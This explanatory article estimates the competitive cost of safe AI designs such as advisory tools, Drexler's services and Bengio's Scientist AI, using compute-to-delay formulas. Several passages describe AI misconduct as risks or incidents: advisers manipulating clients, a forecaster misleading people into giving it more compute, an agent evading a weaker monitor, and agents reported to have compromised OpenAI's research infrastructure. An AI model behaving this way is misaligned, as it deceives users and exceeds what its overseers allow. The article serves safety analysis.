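# What Proposed Safe AI Designs Would Cost in Competitiveness

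## What does it mean for a safe AI design to cost too much, and how is the cost estimated?

An alignment tax, also called a safety tax, is the extra cost of a safe AI compared with an unsafe one of the same kind. The cost can be lost capability or additional money, computing power or time. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Alignment Tax*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With no tax, the safe version performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, the system loses all of its performance when it is made safe.

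Researchers have proposed several designs that would make advanced AI safer by construction. Some would limit systems to giving advice, some would change what training rewards, and some would hold back a model until people had proved that it has certain properties or inspected its internals. Much of the disagreement over these designs is about how much they would reduce a developer's competitiveness, because a company that accepts a large alignment tax may lose its customers, or its lead, to one that does not.

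### How developers build a current model

A developer starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. This stage has traditionally used most of the computing power, or compute. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but isn't specifically trained to help the person typing.

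The next stage is post-training. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post written from inside OpenAI when ChatGPT was new, describes the steps used at that time. Staff collected prompts and example answers and trained the model on them. They then collected human comparisons between answers and trained a second model to predict those comparisons. After that, they applied reinforcement learning, in which the system produces outputs, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring behaviour. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on long mathematics and programming problems. Finally, they connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a code editor so that it can work as an agent, choosing and taking a series of actions towards a goal.

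A safety measure can add cost at any of these stages. The post-training pipeline for GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, but by the time of the post the company could do it in three by reusing data and code. So a tax can shrink with practice. The post warns against extrapolating that trend, because the same techniques stop working once models do tasks that humans struggle to evaluate.

### Losing on price, on quality or on time

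Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the standard definitions in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which assesses each proposal separately on training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Hubinger considers both because doing nothing is also quite safe but doesn't help, since somebody else builds the unsafe system anyway.

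Two months earlier, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had divided competitiveness slightly differently. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if it arrives as early. Hubinger's training competitiveness covers both the cost of building a system and when it arrives. Separating cost from date is useful because more money can sometimes make up for a cost disadvantage but not for a late arrival.

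Impact regularisation modifies a state-of-the-art AI so that it deliberately avoids having large effects on the world. Kokotajlo judged it cost-competitive and fairly date-competitive, since it adds little to what developers already do. But it would be nearly useless as an adviser to a head of government in a contest between great powers, because it would avoid giving advice that had large effects. The same system might compete well in an economy that changes gradually over decades. Kokotajlo called these judgements "hot takes", and they are best read as an illustration. Competitiveness depends as much on the contest as on the design. If one project's AI could improve itself so fast that the first to start wins, a rival system twice as capable at half the price would still lose if it arrived 100 days later.

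How much is too much depends on the buyer. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests that even a 10% penalty might be prohibitive in the market for language models, where customers can easily switch suppliers. Its example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though the products also differed in other ways. The post accepts a much larger tax for AI that does alignment research inside a laboratory, where no outside customer compares the system with a cheaper one. If that work would cost 1% of the next model's development budget, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to 11%, which a developer could bear.

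### Where the estimates come from

The most direct method is a controlled experiment in which researchers apply the safety measure to one of two otherwise identical models and compare the two. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT, the model's scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing pretraining data into that training recovered most of the loss. The main advantage of such a measurement over other estimates is that another laboratory can repeat it. But the result applies only to the model, method and tests used, and developers don't train a frontier model twice just to measure the effect of a safety measure.

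Size is the worst of these limits. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, treats the matter as a measurement problem. For each risk *r*, such as flattery or susceptibility to attack, the alignment burden is the amount of some stated resource that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The resource may be failures to correct, training data or compute, or lost capability. Canale supposes that burden follows a power law in model size *N*:

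B_r(N) = a_r × N^(α_r)

If the exponent α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model, and if it is above 1, the burden grows faster. Canale measured α on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. A reanalysis of other researchers' data on resistance to attack gave 0.60.

Canale also proves why these encouraging figures may not hold for larger models. When several burdens with different exponents are added together, the slope of the total is an average of the exponents, weighted by each risk's share of the total. As the model grows, the risks with high exponents take a larger share. The slope therefore rises with ln *N*, at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents, which can't be negative. Suppose two risks have burdens of 100 × N^0.5 and N^1.2, with *N* measured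 in multiples of the smallest model's size. The combined slope is about 0.5 at the smallest size, 0.9 at a thousand times that size and 1.2 at a million times. Someone who experimented only on small models would wrongly conclude that the burden keeps shrinking relative to model size. In Canale's own data the slopes approached 1 among the larger models, and Canale makes no claim about frontier systems.

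Researchers estimate the cost of a design that nobody has built by reasoning from its description, as Hubinger did throughout. Reinforcement learning in complicated environments looked expensive in 2020 compared with plain language modelling, because each new version of the model has to generate its own data and learns little from each sample. Hubinger added that this comparison wouldn't matter if developers needed reinforcement learning to build anything powerful. They do seem to need it, or at least they all use it, so its expense is now part of what an ordinary unsafe model costs. This kind of argument can identify which step will be expensive and under what conditions, but it can't measure how expensive, and it can go out of date when the competing models change.

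Costing by analogy borrows numbers from another field of engineering. To estimate the cost of a mathematical proof that an AI system is safe, for example, one might take what engineers spent per line on proving ordinary software correct and scale it up. That figure reflects actual spending, but it may not transfer to AI, and the choice of analogy can determine the estimate. *Safety tax functions* contrasts fire-resistant materials, which builders can keep using cheaply in ever larger buildings, with computer security, where each advance in the underlying technology opens new lines of attack and defenders never finish. The tax peaks and then nearly vanishes if AI safety resembles fireproofing, but persists if it resembles computer security. The post expects a mixture to be typical, with a peak that developers must get over followed by a lower continuing charge. A single percentage can therefore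 mislead even if it was accurate when measured.

The remaining way to estimate the cost is expert judgement. *Aligning adds time* states a proposition for readers to vote on. It compares a project that hurries but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25% with one that cuts every corner, where both have the same ideas and similar compute. It proposes that the careful project takes at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. The claimed delay is therefore at least six months if the reckless project needs one year, and at least two years if it needs four or more. Such a judgement can account for difficulties that no experiment has isolated, such as having to rebuild a component that turned out to be impossible to inspect. But it comes without working, so a sceptic can check only the expert's record. Inside knowledge helps only somewhat. *Distinguishing three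 alignment taxes* puts the development cost of InstructGPT at 5–20% of GPT-3's, but calls this a pretty rough guess, even though the company had already finished the project.

### Units, and turning compute into months

These methods produce estimates in different units. Experiments usually give a result in benchmark points. Arguments about training usually give a compute factor, the multiple of ordinary training compute that a safe design needs to reach equal capability. A compute factor used to re-express a loss of capability is called the compute-equivalent cost. For safety measures that run alongside a finished model, the estimate is a running-cost factor. Experts mostly give their estimates in months or years.

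Benchmark points convert into running costs if extra computation at the time of use can buy the points back. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the recipe. If the safe model matches the unsafe one only when it answers every question twice and keeps the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on one task in ten and one attempt otherwise, the average is 1.3 attempts, a tax of 30%. (The post gives 40%, which counts all four attempts as extra.)

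The second example shows that a large cost multiplier need not apply to everything an AI does. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* extends this point to a case where spending 100 times as much on the 0.1% of actions that could do catastrophic harm adds only about 10% to the total cost. The saving depends on recognising those actions beforehand, or on arranging work so that they all pass through a narrow channel, much as companies let only a few employees access the bank account. It doesn't help a design whose extra cost comes from training, because training happens before anyone knows which actions will matter.

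For training costs, the useful conversion is from a compute factor to a delay. It runs through effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. Suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows *g*-fold a year, and that a safe design needs *k* times as much as an unsafe one for the same capability. The safe design reaches today's frontier when effective compute has grown by a factor of *k*. That takes *t* years, where g^t = k, so

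t = ln k / ln g

With *g* = 10, a design that needs twice the compute is 3.6 months late, one that needs ten times as much is 12 months late, and one that needs a hundred times as much is 24 months late. The delay grows with the logarithm of the compute required, so each further factor of ten adds only a year.

Ten is a reasonable figure for *g*, and probably a low one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies yearly improvements in hardware (1.5 times), investment (2.5) and algorithms (3) to get 11.25, then rounds down to 10. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that training compute for the largest models is growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold, for a combined growth of 10 to 30 times. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, also reports fivefold growth in training compute. Ho's best guess for software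 progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Multiplying that by the fivefold growth in compute gives a central *g* of 50 and a range from 10 to 250.

| Growth per year (*g*) | Basis | Delay at *k* = 2 | Delay at *k* = 10 | Delay at *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Training compute alone, Epoch AI | 5.2 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| 10 | Genewein and colleagues | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
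| 30 | Top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 50 | Ho's best guess, Epoch AI | 2.1 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 250 | Top of Ho's interval, Epoch AI | 1.5 months | 5 months | 10 months |

The estimate in any one row is uncertain. Ho calls the evidence on software progress shoddy, since companies rarely disclose training compute and benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long trends. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, so multiplying by a full factor of five may overstate the recent pace. Others think software progress is faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. But because the delay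 depends on the logarithm of *g*, a 25-fold difference in *g*, from 10 to 250, changes the delay by a factor of only 2.4.

Two of the formula's assumptions are more doubtful than the value of *g*. The first is that the safe design benefits from everyone else's software progress. A design that departs far from current practice may not, and then the first row of the table is closer to the truth. The second is that *k* is fixed. Ho describes experiments that compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 training operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If a safe design falls behind its rival as the LSTM did behind the transformer, its delay at *g* = 10 grows from under 10 months to 17 over that range, and keeps growing beyond it. An experiment at a single small scale would not reveal this growth.

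A company that can afford twice the compute today can also avoid the delay from a twofold tax by buying the extra compute. This isn't possible with a hundredfold tax, because the largest training runs already strain the budgets of the richest firms. Human work, such as inspecting a model before release, adds further delays that compute growth doesn't shorten.

### The open-weight lag as a yardstick

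How much a delay of some months matters depends on how far ahead the leader is. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a convenient comparison because the people who run them would not have to follow a safety measure even if all the leading companies adopted it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on the same index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

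By the same formula, a lead of *t* years offsets a g^t-fold increase in training compute. A 93-day lead offsets a factor of 1.8 if *g* is 10 and 2.7 if *g* is 50. A leading developer could therefore roughly double its training compute for safety and stay level with the best free model, or slightly ahead. A tenfold increase would delay the developer by twelve months if *g* is 10 and seven months if *g* is 50, leaving it well behind a model that is free to download.

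The length of the lead is uncertain, which matters for the tenfold case. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index, close to Raschka's result. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions, which are harder for developers to train towards. If the private tests are the better guide, a tenfold design might just fit within the lead. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lead longer.

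Competition among closed models leaves less room for a safety tax. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points on Epoch's capability index. The frontier on that index has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024, and the open-weight comparison suggests a somewhat faster recent pace of 8 points in four months. A 2-point lead therefore equals one to two months of progress, which wouldn't cover even a twofold tax at *g* = 50. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* argues that a safety-conscious developer needs a lead of more than a year.

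## What is lost if an AI only advises and never acts?

A non-agentic AI answers questions, makes predictions or proposes plans, and leaves people to act on them. It appeals as a safe design because it can't send a payment or delete a database on its own. Critics object that it would lose customers to agents, because people would have to do the remaining work themselves and because a system that never acts may end up less intelligent.

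### From tool AI to AI services

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed AI that only advises in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Karnofsky's example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. Karnofsky described both tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all software, and that a tool would have no reason to trick its user.

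An oracle AI is a similar design that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to confine one in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave several reasons, including that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions and that even a perfectly obedient one would give its owner enormous power. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* described Karnofsky's tools as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

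*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed a different way to do without a powerful general agent. Developers would automate AI research piece by piece and use the results to supply a growing range of services, such as translation, engineering design and driving. One of those services would be developing new ones. Each component would do a bounded task, and together they could cover everything people want from advanced AI.

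Later proposals revive the idea of AI as a tool. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre urged developers to build powerful tools but not systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is a predictor meant to have no goals.

### The cost of a person in the loop

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the best-known case against AIs that only advise. The economic half of its argument starts from the observation that customers want results. A driver, for example, wants to arrive, and directions are only a substitute. If an AI only advises, a person has to carry out or approve each step, and as the AI improves, that person becomes the slowest part of the process.

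Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a faster AI can speed up a process that includes a human. If the human part takes a share *s* of the total time, speeding up everything else can multiply the overall speed by at most 1/*s*. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each of a trading algorithm's decisions, so no improvement to the algorithm could more than double the overall speed.

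People who act on an AI's advice may also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, the human partners once won games by choosing well among the program's suggested moves. From about 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by the human partners' mistakes, some as trivial as misclicks. A person who can no longer judge the advice causes delay and adds little safety.

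How much delay depends on how long an action takes compared with its approval. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions of five seconds each, such as opening a file or running a test. It finishes in 500 seconds, or about eight minutes. If a person spends two minutes approving each action, the same job takes about three and a half hours. In general, for *n* actions of *a* seconds each, with an approval time of *h* seconds and a share *p* of actions that need approval, the total time is

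T = n × (a + p × h)

and the slowdown compared with an unsupervised agent is 1 + p × h/a. In this example *h*/*a* is 24.

| Share of actions approved | Total time | Slowdown | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 minutes | 1 | None |
| 1% | 10 minutes | 1.2 | 2 minutes |
| 10% | 28 minutes | 3.4 | 20 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour 48 minutes | 13 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| All | 3 hours 28 minutes | 25 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

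Requiring human approval for only one action in ten removes 90% of the added delay. If only one in a hundred needs approval, a single reviewer could oversee about five agents at once. But a system that takes at least 90 of every 100 actions without asking is an agent with checkpoints, not an adviser, and its safety depends on someone having sorted the risky actions from the harmless ones.

A person could also review the whole plan beforehand. A single ten-minute review would bring the total to 18 minutes, if nothing unexpected forces a change of plan.

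Faster AI makes the slowdown worse, because extra compute doesn't help people read faster. If each action took half a second, the job would take 50 seconds unsupervised, but it would still take three hours and 21 minutes if a person approved every action, which is 241 times as long.

### Drexler's reply

Drexler accepts this argument for what he calls tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares, where speed often decides who wins. Strategic decisions are different because they take effect over months or years. Waiting two minutes for approval adds a negligible delay to a year-long plan, though it would greatly slow a five-second action. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader short of time could still choose quickly among them.

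A laboratory that keeps people involved in research could fall behind one that automates everything, but Drexler argues that this depends on which of three roles people play. Participation means working inside the research loop, which can slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring means watching what the system uses and produces so that people can intervene. People can do both from outside the loop without slowing it. This applies to improving algorithms and training methods, which needn't involve direct contact with the outside world. Drexler doesn't extend the argument to applications that do.

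The services Drexler describes include self-driving cars and other agents with bounded tasks, so the proposal is not limited to advice. Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. The claim that agents "offer no compelling value" is about self-modifying agents with general intelligence and open-ended goals. If that claim is right, a company gives up little by not building such agents, but it could still give up a great deal by not building anything that acts.

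Even the narrower claim has a gap, because Drexler expected developers to build broad systems from specialised components, whereas they now train one general model and put it to many uses. A bounded product may therefore contain an unbounded model. Some buyers also want open-ended agents, and Drexler mentions agents told simply to make money as a particularly difficult problem.

### Whether acting makes an AI more intelligent

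The other half of Branwen's argument begins with a proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. This is because an agent can choose to only communicate, in which case it behaves as a tool. Branwen adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also doesn't account for compute. Training an agent can take much more of it, as Branwen acknowledges, so with a fixed amount of compute the tool might still perform better.

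The more important claim is that a system learns better if it can choose what to compute, what to look up and what to try. Branwen's examples of choosing what to compute include attention, which lets a network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input, and adaptive computation, which lets it spend longer on hard parts. Both improve performance, but they happen entirely inside the network, so an AI that only advises can use them as freely as one that acts on the world.

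Choosing what to look up can greatly reduce the data a system needs. Suppose an AI has to locate a cut-off point on a line to within 1% of the line's length. It needs on the order of 100 examples if they are drawn at random, but only seven if each question halves the remaining range. An adviser can ask such questions too, but if a person has to fetch the answers, the waits add up, as they do when a person must approve each action. Waiting for seven answers is tolerable, but reinforcement learning would require a separate wait for each trial, which would be too slow.

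The argument is strongest where an AI needs to learn by trying things out. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first reached professional level by learning to predict human moves. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained. Branwen's other example is a robot arm learning to grip. A dataset of random movements would probably include no successful grips, so a system that learned only from it would have nothing to imitate.

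A developer can train an AI as an agent in simulation and then sell it as an adviser. AlphaGo, for example, learned by playing simulated games, and the finished program could have recommended moves to a human player. This approach would preserve most of the capability but weaken the safety case, because training might have given the system goals that it could pursue through its advice.

Drexler's partial remedy is to score advice by what would happen if the client followed it. Suppose a client has a 30% chance of accepting a plan worth 100 and a 90% chance of accepting one worth 60, and a rejected plan is worth nothing. An adviser trained to produce results compares 0.3 × 100 = 30 with 0.9 × 60 = 54, so it recommends the worse plan or learns to oversell the better one. An adviser scored on a plan's value once accepted compares 100 with 60, so it recommends the better plan, and manipulating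 the client would not raise its score. Drexler warns that competition may still favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear, so honest advice could also carry a commercial cost.

The strictest kind of adviser is a language model that has had only pretraining. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines how competitive such a model would be. A user would describe, for example, a web page where a skilled researcher has published a solution to a problem, and the model would predict the page's contents. This approach is competitive in training because developers pretrain their models anyway.

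Performance competitiveness is more doubtful. A model that predicts human writing can safely predict the work of capable people. But if a user asks for something far beyond human ability, the most likely author may be another AI, possibly a dangerous one, and the model would then predict what that AI would write. Safe use is therefore limited to roughly human-level work. A company that stopped at pretraining would also miss the gains from reinforcement learning.

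### What agency is worth today

To isolate the value of agency, an experiment would need to give the same people the same model and tasks, and vary only whether the model can act. Most of the available evidence is much less controlled than that.

Usage figures show strong demand for AI agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, with the use of ChatGPT. It measures output in tokens, the small units of text that a model generates. In June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the two products' combined output among OpenAI's own staff, 63.3% among outside organisations and 16.5% among individuals. The number of weekly Codex users had grown more than fivefold since January.

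Those shares overstate how many people prefer an agent. Fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users in organisations. An agent also generates a lot of text that nobody reads or pays for separately, so its share of tokens doesn't measure its share of value or revenue. OpenAI's staff are an unusually favourable group because they have no usage limits and know the systems well.

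The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate acting from advising, because ChatGPT, the adviser and the more popular of the two, is already partly an agent. Johnston and colleagues found that 22% of exchanges with ChatGPT used an external tool such as a web browser, compared with 60% of exchanges with Codex.

Yang and colleagues (2026), whose work Johnston and colleagues summarise, compared Perplexity's search product with its more autonomous product, Computer, on matched tasks. Computer did substantially more of the work, shortened completion times and widened the range of tasks that people attempted. This is good evidence that a more autonomous product is worth more to its users, though the two products may also differ in other ways.

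*Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) controls for differences between users by having the same programmers do similar tasks with a copilot, which suggests code as they work, and with an agent. The participants were experienced with copilots but new to agents, so the comparison may understate how much agents help people who are used to them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, has the most detailed figures from inside a laboratory. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures measure how much agents can do alone, but not how much better they are than AIs that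 only advise. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so the rise may not be due only to more capable agents.

In a hypothetical survey in the same report, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep frontier coding agents. A team that values its agents at 30% of its compute would need about 1.4 times as much compute (1/0.7) to make up for losing them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, this is a delay of just under two months, about as long as OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in September.

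The conversion is rough because a team's research budget is different from the compute in a training run. The researchers were also valuing the agents' capability and autonomy together, so an equally capable adviser would presumably recover part of the loss. Still, this is one of the few estimates of how much is lost by doing without agents, and it is far smaller than the 25-fold slowdown in the approval example.

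An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), helps to explain the difference. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labour, which would be impossible if people approved every action. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. This resembles Drexler's division of labour, in which people choose the objectives and agents do bounded work.

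Agents can also set a developer back, and those delays should be weighed against the time agents save. After its agents compromised research infrastructure in July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Advisers without access to that infrastructure would have avoided the interruption. But two weeks is a modest delay if agents save the company months, and developers have plainly decided that agents are worth it. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* offers a simple explanation: agents make business sense and users want them.

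### Turning an adviser into an agent

An adviser can become an agent with very little programming. A short program gives the model a goal and prompts it for the next step, carries out that step on a computer, adds the result to the conversation, and repeats. People connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of OpenAI opening access to it in 2020.

A planning tool might recommend that it be allowed to act. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking such a tool for the best plan that stays within its owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be one that the AI carries out itself. To keep the AI as only an adviser, the owner would then have to reject the plan it ranked highest.

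How well the loop works affects both the design's competitiveness and its safety. If good advice is enough to run a good agent, the developer of an adviser gives up little capability, and any customer who wants an agent can make one with a short program. But then the system is safe only while its users choose not to run that program. If advice alone makes a clumsy agent, perhaps because the model has never practised recovering from its own mistakes, the design is harder to misuse, but rivals that train their models on long chains of actions keep a real advantage. An advocate of advisers therefore can't claim that a model gives up almost nothing and also that nobody could turn it into a capable agent.

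An adviser turned into an agent could still be safer than a model trained as an agent from the start. Its goal comes from the program around it, which people can read and change, and they can inspect the question and answer at each step. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also watch for automated requests that use it this way and refuse them, but it can't do this once the weights are available to download.

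## What would Bengio's Scientist AI cost to build and run?

Yoshua Bengio, a neural-network researcher who won the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build an AI adviser that has no goals to pursue through its advice. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the design, which he calls Scientist AI. In a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio predicted that a Scientist AI would cost about as much to train as an ordinary model and would probably be more capable. If so, its alignment tax would be zero or negative. But LawZero doesn't plan to demonstrate its first working products until 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, so for now these predictions rest on arguments about the design.

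### How the design works

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of the design. An ordinary language model learns to produce what a person might write, including flattery and lies. LawZero would first relabel the training text so that nearly everything in it becomes a record that someone made a claim, with the source and date attached. For example, a web page asserting that the Earth is flat would become the true statement that the Flat Earth Society claimed this in 2025. LawZero would enter only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts.

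These facts would be a small part of the data, and few would concern people or politics. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the facts are mainly meant to teach the model a separate format for statements about the world. Users could then use that format to ask about psychology or history, where the data are almost entirely claims.

Developers would next train a neural network, the predictor, to give a probability for any statement that is either true or false. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from an initial belief and updating it on all the data:

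P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context the user supplies, D_n is the dataset of *n* relabelled records, and P_0 is the prior, or initial belief, which is meant to favour simpler explanations of the world.

Suppose the prior probability that a drug has a certain side effect is 20%. A website would report the side effect 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. Once the website has reported it, the posterior is

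(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

The report is evidence, but not proof, that the side effect is real. A model that had learned to imitate the website would just repeat the claim.

Another component, the explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could account for the observed ones. To explain the website's report, it has to include the statement that the side effect is real, and it might add that the author sells a rival drug. The predictor then assigns a probability to each proposed statement. This trains it to judge what is true even in fields with no verified facts. During use, the explainer can draw several sets of these statements, and the system averages the predictor's answers over them.

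Developers may not adjust the predictor at any point in training based on the consequences of its answers, a rule Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. It rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, as well as subtler feedback such as choosing between saved versions of the model by how well each did after release. They worry that a system rewarded for accurate long-run forecasts could do better by making the world easier to predict, or by misleading people into giving it more compute. A Scientist AI learns only from a fixed set of past records, though developers can add later events to its successor's data as ordinary evidence.

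Finally, ordinary code around the predictor decides whether to release each answer. This guardrail queries the predictor about the probability of a specified harm, first if the answer goes out and then if it doesn't. It withholds the answer when

logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold) ≥ α

where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and α is a threshold that people choose. They describe the harm in ordinary language, because Bengio doubts that anyone could write a formula for it.

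Scoring answers in log-odds affects which ones the guardrail withholds from customers. An answer that raises a risk from one in a million to ten in a million scores 2.3, while one that raises it from 10% to 20% scores only 0.8. With α set at 1, the guardrail would withhold the first answer and release the second, although the second adds far more risk. Bengio and colleagues set a floor under very small probabilities, which would keep the guardrail from withholding the first answer if the floor is high enough.

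These restrictions allow the paper to prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. The paper argues that this product is tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards coordination. In its example, harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, a share of 10^−20,000 would make them all.

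The paper doesn't rely on independence, and it acknowledges that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. The result also covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

### Bengio's estimates

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the cost of training a Scientist AI shouldn't be "really significantly different" from that of current models, because only the training objective and the presentation of the data would change. A Scientist AI could use the same kind of network, the same optimisation method and the same raw text. If this is right, it would also benefit from other developers' improvements to all three, which would make any delay shorter than if it were cut off from them.

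Bengio and colleagues argue that a developer who builds a Scientist AI instead of an ordinary language model, using the same data and compute, should lose no essential capability. Anyone could recover ordinary next-word predictions from a good Scientist AI by asking it, for each possible next word, how likely the text is to continue with that word. They call this an engineering requirement and haven't tested whether current training methods meet it.

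The figure of double the compute applies when a company keeps its existing agent and adds a Scientist AI of equal capability to check the agent's actions. Rob Wiblin suggested it when he interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reasoning that the company would have to build two models instead of one, and Bengio replied that this was roughly right. Elsewhere in the interview, Bengio said that a guardrail wouldn't need as much compute as the agent, because predicting harm is a narrower job. But he also warned that an agent could defeat a less capable monitor by finding harmful actions that the monitor wrongly passes. A company that used less compute for the guardrail would therefore get weaker protection, so double the compute seems a fair estimate for the version Bengio wants.

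If effective compute grows tenfold a year, needing twice as much would set a company back 3.6 months unless it bought the extra compute. That is roughly the lead that the best closed models have over the best open-weight one. The running cost may be less of an obstacle, since companies already pay for monitoring. Wiblin's example was Anthropic, which used one copy of Claude Mythos to monitor another. Replacing the monitoring copy of such a model with a Scientist AI of the same size might add little to the running cost, but the company would still have to pay for the second training run.

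Bengio said that training a full-scale Scientist AI from scratch would cost billions of dollars. This is the price of training any model of that size. It would be an extra cost only for a company that trained a Scientist AI in addition to its usual model instead of replacing it.

Bengio's most optimistic estimate is that a Scientist AI would be more capable than a standard model given the same data and compute. One reason is that the explainer has to break an argument into statements that the predictor can check separately, whereas a current model's written reasoning can sound convincing without supporting its conclusion. The other is that a model that has learned causes should cope better when circumstances change, because the causes stay the same. Wiblin doubted this because companies would presumably be investing in the approach if it worked better. Bengio answered that the companies hadn't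 yet seen the mathematics and were too absorbed in short-term competition to consider a different approach.

That reply explains why companies might overlook a better method, but it isn't evidence that the method is better. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but that isn't evidence either, because it concerns the predictor's accuracy. A perfectly accurate predictor could still lose customers to an agent that does their work.

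### Costs that the estimates leave out

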